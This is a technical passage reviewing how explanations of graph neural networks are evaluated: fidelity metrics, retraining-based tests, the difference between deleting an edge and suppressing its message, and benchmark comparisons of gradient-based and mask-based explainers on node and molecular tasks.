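*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with retraining, which Rong and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2022. If an explainer removes a different pattern from each class, the gaps can reveal the class. A retrained network can use them to stay accurate, which makes a good explainer look bad. GInX-Eval also trains on graphs that the explainer has cut, so it can leak class information in the same way, though the sharp drop in the house-and-grid test shows that leakage doesn't always keep accuracy high.

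GInX-Eval is also limited by the amount of computation it needs. Testing 12 explainers at nine levels takes 108 rounds of fine-tuning for each combination of dataset and architecture. Amara and colleagues offer it as a way to check other metrics and annotated explanations, not as a routine score.

### Removing a few edges at random

Robust Fidelity, the remedy Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes fewer edges from the graph and leaves the network unchanged. The robust version of Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ and keeps all other edges. The robust version of Fid− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability α₂. The researchers set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 and averaged over 50 random draws. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original scores.

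One study tested which metric orders explanations correctly by taking planted or annotated explanations and making them worse, dropping between 0% and 90% of the right edges and adding between 0% and 90% of the wrong ones. It then computed the rank correlation between each metric and the number of edits separating an explanation from the right one. This correlation would be −1 for a perfect Fid+ and 1 for a perfect Fid−.

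| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
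| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The original Fid+ had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, so a published ranking based on it could easily be reversed. The robust scores were nearly perfect in seven. In the eighth, the GIN on Tree-Grid, a node-classification task with planted grids, all the scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. It may also have learned to classify nodes without the grid, in which case the reversed order would be due more to the reference explanation than to the metric.

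The near-perfect correlations show that Robust Fidelity detects missing edges, but not whether it detects superfluous ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each amount of added wrong edges and then averaged them, so only the share of missing right edges varied within each calculation. They also say that their scores, like the originals, do not correct for an explanation's size.

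Robust Fidelity can also miss the joint effect of redundant edges, because each draw removes only a small random share of the explanation. With α₁ = 0.1, an explanation of two edges stays intact in 81% of draws and loses both edges in only 1%. Suppose either edge is enough for the prediction, and removing both lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The original Fid+ is then 1, but the robust version is 0.01. With 50 draws, there is a 61% chance that no draw removes both edges, in which case the estimate is exactly 0. With such small cuts, Robust Fidelity is close to an average of the effects of single removals.

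### Fine-tuning once for every explainer

F-Fidelity combines the two previous remedies. It fine-tunes one copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction β of each input. It then tests every explainer on that copy, so no explainer's choices can influence the training, and adding another explainer requires no new fine-tuning.

The test itself removes a random part of the explanation, but never more than a share β of the input. If the input has 1,000 elements and β = 0.1, the test can remove at most 100. Removing half of a 500-element explanation would exceed that limit, so F-Fidelity removes a fifth of it instead. Robust Fidelity has no such limit, and Zheng and colleagues point out that removing even a modest share of a large explanation can produce an unfamiliar input.

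The F-Fidelity paper tested its metric by adding increasing noise to a good explainer, which gives a known ranking without any planted answer. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics, including the original fidelity scores, which sometimes ranked a random explainer above better ones. If the explainer is faithful, one can also infer the size of the true explanation from the point where the score stops being flat as the mask grows.

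These experiments used images, time series and text. Graphs may be harder, because removing a random 10% of edges can cut a molecule into pieces, while removing 10% of the pixels leaves the rest of a photograph in place. Adding noise to one explainer is also an easier test than comparing two explainers that make different kinds of mistake. The fine-tuned copy is altered less than the network in GInX-Eval, but it is still a different network from the original and may rely on an edge differently.

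### Two meanings of removing an edge

Even with familiar graphs and equal sizes, a fidelity score depends on whether the test deletes an edge, so that the network recomputes degrees and attention (structural deletion), or keeps the edge and zeroes its message (message suppression). For the edge b–c in the earlier one-layer GCN, the two operations change the logit in opposite directions.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two operations give the same output if, in every layer, adding a zero message does not change the result of combining messages and the weights on the surviving messages do not depend on which other edges exist. The proof goes layer by layer. If the node vectors match under both operations before a layer, the surviving messages and their weights also match and the zero messages add nothing, so the node vectors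 still match after the layer.

A GIN meets both conditions. Mean aggregation violates the first because a zero message still counts in the denominator. A GCN's degree scaling and a GAT's attention violate the second. On a small irregular graph with untrained networks, the largest difference between the two operations was 0 for a GIN, 0.61 for a GCN and 0.72 for GATv2, a later version of GAT.

The choice between deleting an edge and suppressing its message also affects explainers, because many of them weaken edges to compute their scores. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients for edges. One applies the edge weight before the network computes degrees or attention, which corresponds to deletion. The other multiplies the finished message by the weight, which corresponds to suppression. They tested each version's edge ranking under both operations, removing up to half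 the edges in steps of 10% and measuring the area under the curve of the drop in logit.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, with 40 trained networks for each combination of dataset and architecture (ten random seeds at each of four depths). The nine GIN combinations served as controls, and the two operations agreed on them to within 0.00001. Excluding the toxicity dataset Tox21, whose networks had learned almost nothing, left 11 combinations of a dataset with a GCN or GATv2. In nine of the 11, each ranking had the larger area when tested with the operation that had produced it. The table gives eight of the 11, including both exceptions.

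| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion-based ranking when the test deletes edges | Lead of the suppression-based ranking when the test suppresses messages |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
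| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

The areas cover removal shares from 0 to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives the average difference in logits. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, the deletion-based ranking lowered the logit by about 1.8 more on average than the other ranking when the test deleted edges, but lowered it less when the test suppressed messages. Both rankings came from integrated gradients on the same network. A gap of this size between two different explainers could therefore come from a mismatch between one explainer and the test, rather than from a worse method.

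Other details of the test changed some of the results. With probabilities instead of logits, each ranking still won under its own operation in nine of the 11 combinations, though not the same nine. Di Mauro and colleagues had treated the two directions of an undirected edge as separate edges. When they counted them as one edge, each ranking won under its own operation in all 11.

The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. Its usual implementation, in the PyTorch Geometric library, masks messages after normalisation and so corresponds to suppression. When the researchers kept its rankings fixed and changed only the test, the area changed measurably in seven of the 11 combinations, and five of those changes favoured suppression. They also built a deletion-based version, but each version outperformed the other under its own operation in only four combinations.

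GNNExplainer's randomness makes that comparison hard to interpret. Five runs on the same graph and trained network often produced only weakly correlated rankings. This variation must come from the explainer, whereas the variation that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov found could have come from retraining the network. In a separate pilot, there was no sign that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 steps.

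The choice between deletion and suppression depends on the question. Deletion suits a chemist who wants to know what would happen without a bond, though the resulting molecule may be impossible. If a developer wants to know whether a message carried useful information, suppression is the relevant test, but it can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend stating the operation, the output, the class and the unit of removal with every fidelity score, and testing both operations when the question doesn't determine which to use.

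The same ambiguity may explain why Amara and colleagues found that, on every dataset except Benzene, the three most faithful explainers changed when edges were deleted instead of having their weights set to zero. Their deletion method also removes nodes, which then no longer contribute to the readout. This matters even in a GIN, where deleting an edge and setting its weight to zero otherwise have the same effect.

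### When the planted answer is the wrong one

Comparing explanations with a planted structure avoids removing parts of the graph, but the network may not use that structure. In an example from Faber and colleagues, the network detects only motif B and answers A whenever B is missing. In a graph that contains motif A, removing A leaves the answer unchanged, so Fid+ is about 0. Keeping only A, or any other part without B, also leaves the answer unchanged. Fidelity scores therefore correctly show that each of these parts is sufficient for the answer and none is necessary. Comparison with the planted motif would instead give a perfect score for highlighting A.

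Robust Fidelity's high correlations were measured against planted and annotated edges, which may not be the edges the network relied on. If a network used only half of a planted motif, an accurate metric's score should not change when the other half is removed, so a perfect correlation would be evidence against the metric. Amara and colleagues say they can't tell whether annotated explanations get poor faithfulness scores because the network misjudges unfamiliar graphs or because it relies on different edges from those the annotators marked. Their fine-tuning test shows that the annotated edges help to predict the label, but the original network may still have relied on other edges.

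Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, 2023) applied several faithfulness measures to networks that produce their own explanations and found limitations in both the networks and the measures. According to a summary by Di Mauro and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model.

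The coloured star graphs from the GraphMask experiment show how a poor explanation can score well. The network counts the edges of each colour, yet a single edge of the winning colour has a nearly perfect Fid− as an explanation. Its Fid+ would be close to 0 unless the two colours were almost tied, so reporting both scores would show that this explanation is poor, though it would not necessarily do so for the ones that Azzolin and colleagues constructed.

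## Which family scores better when both are tested?

Gradient times input and integrated gradients scored best in *Measuring What Matters*, a July 2026 benchmark that tested eight explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs across ten tasks. Five datasets each supplied one node task and one edge task: Cora, a network of GitHub developers, synthetic graphs with planted houses, a network of films from MovieLens, and a random graph whose target values follow a formula the researchers chose. The paper reports about two million explanations. With 100 predictions per task, ten tasks, two architectures and eight explainers, at most 16,000 of these can be distinct cases. The rest are presumably repeated runs, which the researchers used to check whether an explainer gives the same answer twice.

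Their main score, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking with random rankings. For edges, the researchers

- remove edges in order of their scores until the predicted class changes, or until they have removed 100
- remove the same number of edges in random order
- count the share of steps at which the explainer's order has left a lower output than the random order
- average this share over at least 30 random orders

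If the class probability after each of four removals is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in the explainer's order, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in a random order, the pertinence is 3/4, because the tie at the first step counts as a failure. A random ranking scores 0.5 only if ties are rare, so a score below 0.5 doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than chance. The score also doesn't measure the size of each difference.

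The researchers replace feature values with those of a typical node from another class instead of removing them. The table gives the averages for node classification.

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Features replaced before the class changes | Edges removed before the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
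| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Deconvnet | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

On edges, integrated gradients outscored GNNExplainer 0.87 to 0.54, but needed only about six fewer edges to change the predicted class. That difference may be small partly because the count stops at 100 or when the receptive field runs out of edges, so a node whose class never changes adds the same number for every explainer.

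The top methods ranked similarly in the other tasks. Across all four task types, edge pertinence ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 for gradient times input and from 0.48 to 0.60 for GNNExplainer. Feature pertinence ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for gradient times input and from 0.60 to 0.90 for GNNExplainer.

### The sign of the gradient

Saliency scored much lower on edges than gradient times input, although both use the same derivative. An ordinary edge has weight 1, so multiplying its gradient by its weight changes nothing. The gap probably comes from the gradient's sign, which saliency ignores. Saliency can therefore put an edge that counts strongly against the class at the top of the ranking, and removing that edge raises the output.

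The regression results support this explanation. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet change how gradients pass through a ReLU, but the regression networks used leaky ReLUs. The two methods had identical pertinence on both features and edges in those tasks, which suggests that both had reduced to the plain gradient with its sign. Their edge pertinence was 1.00 for node regression, compared with 0.57 for saliency and 0.48 for GNNExplainer, so discarding the sign, as saliency does, apparently lowered the score almost as much as switching to a mask.

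Saliency has a different problem on features: in Cora, it can give high scores to words that a document doesn't contain. If the replacement document doesn't contain them either, the output doesn't change and the step counts as a failure. Gradient times input gives these words a score of 0. GNNExplainer may have a similar advantage if its mask only multiplies the features, because the weight on a feature value of 0 can't affect the prediction and the size penalty lowers that weight.

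### Do mask methods lack access to the model?

*Measuring What Matters* says that GNNExplainer and GraphMask had weak results because they have no access to the model's internals and rely on random perturbations. This can't be right as stated, because both methods learn their masks from gradients that pass through the trained network. The same paper describes GraphMask's gates as differentiable. GNNExplainer's scores also count against the explanation, since it had the same access to the model when it scored 0.90 on features as when it scored 0.54 on edges.

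A more plausible cause is that GNNExplainer stops optimising too early, when its edge weights may still be near their random starting values. Running it for more steps on the same networks would test this.

GraphMask may have had a different disadvantage, because the benchmark seems to have trained new gates for every prediction. Each explanation took between 3.4 and 12.4 seconds, depending on the task type, whereas a GraphMask that has already learned its gates needs only two passes through the network. On the coloured star graphs, the version trained separately for each prediction missed most of the relevant edges. The benchmark's advice to avoid GraphMask may apply only to that version.

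### Run times and repeatability

On an Nvidia A100 GPU, the methods that need one backward pass took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation. Integrated gradients took 0.73 to 1.32 seconds in three of the four task types, and GNNExplainer took 0.87 to 2.74 seconds across all four. Integrated gradients hardly improved on gradient times input in any task, so the researchers recommend gradient times input as the default. This small difference suggests that saturation was rare in these two-layer networks, or that it seldom changed the ranking.

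The gradient methods gave the same scores on every run, so their stability was 1.00. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99, but the measure is lenient. It scales two sets of scores to length 1 each and subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Two unrelated sets of edge weights, each spread evenly between 0.43 and 0.57, would get about 0.94. High stability is therefore compatible with the weak correlation that Di Mauro and colleagues found between the rankings from different GNNExplainer runs.

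The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM, PGExplainer or SubgraphX. The researchers required every explainer to score both features and edges, to handle classification and regression for nodes and edges, and to have an open-source licence. They acknowledge that this excluded several methods designed for graphs. Their own library is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check how it computes edge scores.

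The benchmark also had no graph classification tasks, and all its networks were shallow. He and colleagues had found that edge gradients rarely change sign in node classification but almost always do in graph classification, so there was already reason to expect gradients to do well on the benchmark's tasks.

### Molecules with marked answers

Gradients do less well on graph classification. In the experiments for NICE, published in August 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a GIN on each of eight molecular tasks and compared the explainers' edge rankings with the bonds identified as correct by chemists or chemical rules.

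Four of the tasks come from B-XAIC, a 2025 benchmark of 50,000 drug-like molecules in which every relevant atom and bond is marked. In one task, the network detects indole groups, which consist of two fused rings. In another, it detects PAINS, chemical patterns that often cause false positives in drug screening. The other two tasks are predicting whether a molecule has more than four rings and predicting whether any ring has more than six atoms.

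The table gives the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen marked edge ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random ranking would average 50.

| Task | Saliency | Guided backpropagation | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 84.9 | 73.9 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Benzene ring | 64.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 86.6 |
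| Alkane and carbonyl | 34.3 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 73.5 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| Indole | 66.3 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 82.9 |
| PAINS | 67.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 64.4 | 76.5 |
| More than four rings | 46.0 | 46.9 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 67.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| Average | 63.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 |

Saliency beat GNNExplainer on six of the eight tasks, but it did so badly on the other two that the two methods' averages are almost the same. PGExplainer, which also learns a mask, beat saliency on six of the eight. These results give little reason to rank one family above the other, and the table leaves out gradient times input and integrated gradients, the best gradient methods in *Measuring What Matters*.

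Saliency scored 34.3 on alkane and carbonyl, which is worse than chance. It tended to rank the marked edges below the rest and put none of them in its top 30%. Saturation could produce this pattern, but the network's 100% accuracy on this task isn't enough to conclude that its logit was flat. The network may also have relied on atoms outside the marked groups.

### Shrinking a message or adding noise

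Luo and colleagues argue that soft masks have a flaw they call scale drift. A mask multiplies a message by a weight ρ between 0 and 1, which removes information but also makes the numbers smaller. With ρ = 0.5, a message keeps half its length. The next layer then starts from smaller embeddings, so the difference in scale can grow with depth. If the prediction changes, it is hard to know whether the network lost information or received numbers outside its usual range.

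Their alternative replaces the missing part of a message with noise:

new message = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here m is the original message and ε is a random vector of the same length. If m = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ρ = 0.25, a mask shrinks m to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. The noisy version is half of m plus about 0.87 · ε. Its expected squared length is 0.25 · 25 + 0.75 · 25 = 25, the same as that of m, because the direction of ε is random and the cross term averages to zero.

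To explain a prediction, NICE uses a small trained network that gives each edge a value of ρ. The network is trained to keep the original prediction likely across 16 random draws of noise, with penalties for variation between draws and for large values of ρ. NICE then raises all the values from 0 to their learned levels in 16 steps. At each step it computes how much a small increase in each ρ would reduce the loss of confidence, then sums these gradients to score the edges. NICE, which has the highest average in the table, thus combines a learned perturbation with a form of integrated gradients.

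The evidence that noise is better than shrinking is mixed. To test the type of perturbation separately from the choice of edges, the researchers kept the marked edges and either zeroed the other messages or replaced them with noise. On the two ring tasks, noise reduced the change in the graph's embedding by 70.9% on average and the loss of confidence by 78.8%. On the other four datasets they examined, they kept either the marked edges or an equal number of random ones, and noise caused a larger loss of confidence than zeroing in six of the eight settings. This makes sense because a random message can mislead a network as well as remove evidence.

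Scale drift also can't fully explain GNNExplainer's results, because PGExplainer shrinks messages too and averaged ten points higher. Running GNNExplainer with its mask replaced by noise, and nothing else changed, would show how much the shrinkage lowers its score. Plain gradients avoid the problem because they use the unaltered graph, but integrated gradients for edges also use graphs with weakened messages.

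### Comparisons that include Grad-CAM

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, compared Grad-CAM with mask methods on ten graph-classification datasets. Their score, where higher is better, is deletion fidelity minus sufficiency fidelity, averaged over explanations that leave out 50% to 90% of the graph. The model's output on the full graph cancels, so the score is its output on the explanation alone minus its output on the rest of the graph.

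| Dataset | Grad-CAM, GIN | GNNExplainer, GIN | Grad-CAM, GCN | GNNExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 12.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 16.3 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| NCI1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| NCI109 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| DHFR | 7.8 | 2.8 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| BZR | 15.7 | 8.2 | 22.3 | −0.2 |
| IMDB-BINARY | −4.0 | 14.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| ENZYMES | 0.0 | 10.2 | −0.9 | 6.0 |
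| PROTEINS | −5.2 | 15.7 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| DD | 69.6 | 29.5 | 66.9 | 20.1 |

The six datasets at the top contain small molecules, and Grad-CAM won 11 of the 12 comparisons on them. GNNExplainer won all six on IMDB-BINARY, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, whose graphs represent film actors and proteins. These graphs have more edges per node than the molecules, so their final embeddings mix more neighbours, which could blur Grad-CAM's scores. But density can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM won easily on DD, another protein dataset that is denser than the molecules. ENZYMES is also weak evidence, because the networks were right only 40% and 34% of the time.

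PGExplainer's results were similar to GNNExplainer's overall. It beat Grad-CAM on five of ten datasets with the GIN and on four with the GCN.

GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through the network, scored within 0.7 points of each other on all ten datasets with the GCNs, but differed by up to 82 points with the GINs. The close agreement on the GCNs is a reason for caution, because two such different methods are unlikely to agree that closely by chance. Something in the implementation or the test may have made their rankings alike.

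Chen and colleagues' SeeExplainer, which applies occlusion to groups of nodes, beat every other method on all ten datasets. It splits the graph into groups, removes each group or connecting edge, and keeps those whose removal lowers the output more than removing the average edge does. However, its fidelity differed by less than a millionth between sparsity levels, so it evidently returned the same explanation every time, while the other methods had to meet each size limit. Its large lead therefore doesn't come from a comparison at equal size.

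Feng and colleagues did match explanation sizes when they compared their exact version of integrated gradients with Grad-CAM, ordinary integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and FlowX, which scores the routes messages take through the layers. The exact version had the best deletion and sufficiency fidelity on five datasets. This result may not carry over to ReLU networks, where the gradient can change abruptly along the integration path.

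### Earlier comparisons

In 2021, Kasanishi and colleagues found that the best method depended on the task. They compared gradient methods, GNNExplainer, removing one edge at a time, and their own adaptation of LIME, a general-purpose explainer. The adaptation weakens randomly chosen edges many times, then fits a linear model that predicts the GNN's output from the edge weights. The linear model's coefficients are the edge scores.

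| Explainer | House edges found | Benzene edges found | Removal score, Cora | Removal score, Coauthor | Removal score, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME variant | 67% | 99% | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Removal of single edges | 80% | 90% | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | 91% | 62% | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| GNNExplainer | 87% | 44% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 88% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0 |
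| Random | 15% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

The removal score is the area under the curve of the drop in output as the top five edges are removed. Single-edge removal should do well on this test because it ranks edges by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Saliency still reached 71% to 83% of single-edge removal's score. GNNExplainer, which had nearly matched saliency on the planted houses, reached 38% at best.

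Kasanishi and colleagues attribute the LIME variant's success to its ability to capture interactions between edges. The removal scores don't support this, because single removals, which ignore interactions, did slightly better on all three datasets. A linear model also has no term for interactions and can only average an edge's effect over many combinations of the others. The LIME variant's clearer benefit is speed. It took 79 seconds per explanation on the Amazon network and 1.0 seconds on Cora, while removing every edge in turn took 705 and 3.6 seconds.

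Jaume and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation on breast tissue in 2020. They took the cell nuclei that each explainer scored highest and measured properties that pathologists use, such as roundness. An explainer did well if the distributions of these properties differed clearly between tumour types. The team avoided removal tests, arguing that GNNExplainer has high fidelity by design because it searches for a subgraph that reproduces the prediction.

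This makes the scores meaningful to pathologists, but it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. An explainer that always highlighted the most abnormal nuclei could separate the tumour types well even if those nuclei had no effect on the network's prediction.

*Measuring What Matters* cites GraphFramEx (2022), GraphXAI (2023), B-XAIC and two other benchmarks as consistent with its finding that gradient methods follow the model closely. GraphFramEx measured fidelity on real-world graphs, while GraphXAI used generated graphs with known correct explanations, so the agreement covers more than one kind of test. But two of the five share authors with *Measuring What Matters*, so their support is not fully independent.

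### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Predictions and networks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring What Matters* | Nodes and edges; two-layer GCN and GAT | Deletion or replacement against random orders | Gradient times input and integrated gradients lead; GNNExplainer is close on features in node classification |
| Luo and colleagues | Molecules; GIN | Agreement with marked bonds | NICE leads; PGExplainer beats saliency and GNNExplainer, which tie on average |
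| Chen and colleagues | Whole graphs; GIN and GCN | Deletion minus sufficiency fidelity | Grad-CAM beats GNNExplainer in 13 of 20 cases |
| Feng and colleagues | One node task and four graph tasks; polynomial GIN | Deletion and sufficiency fidelity at equal size | Exact integrated gradients lead |
| Kasanishi and colleagues | Nodes; GCN | Planted edges and removal | Saliency finds most planted edges; single removals and the LIME variant win the removal test |
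| Kasanishi and colleagues | Molecules; gated GNN | Agreement with benzene rings | LIME variant leads; Grad-CAM beats saliency and GNNExplainer |

The kind of prediction matters most clearly for Grad-CAM. It was near chance on every node-level task that Kasanishi and colleagues tried but did well on the benzene rings, as its averaging over nodes would suggest. Saliency found more of the house edges than of the benzene edges.

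Whether an explainer scores features, nodes or edges can matter as much as the method it uses. In node classification, GNNExplainer came close to the best gradient methods when scoring features but did little better than chance when scoring edges in the same networks. Some comparisons also convert node scores into edge scores or the reverse, which can handicap whichever family needs the conversion.

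Scores can change a lot with the architecture. On MUTAG, DeepLIFT scored 30.2 with a GIN and 1.9 with a GCN. However, Chen and colleagues tested explainers on only one trained network per dataset and architecture, the most accurate of 20. The GIN and GCN also differed in depth. Some of the gap may therefore come from the particular networks they trained. Testing the explainers on all 20 would show how much scores vary between networks with the same architecture.

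The size of the explanation limits some scores. Luo and colleagues computed recall on the top 30% of edges. In the ring-counting task, the marked bonds make up 61% of all edges on average, so recall could reach only about 50% even with a perfect ranking. NICE had a recall of 44%. Saliency had 28%, slightly below the 30% for random edges. In such a task, recall differences between explainers look smaller than they would with a larger explanation.

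The type of removal could also have lowered GNNExplainer's scores. Its usual implementation suppresses messages, whereas *Measuring What Matters* and Kasanishi and colleagues removed edges from the graph. But saliency doesn't simulate deletion either, and it did much better than GNNExplainer in the removal test on all three networks that Kasanishi and colleagues used, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap.
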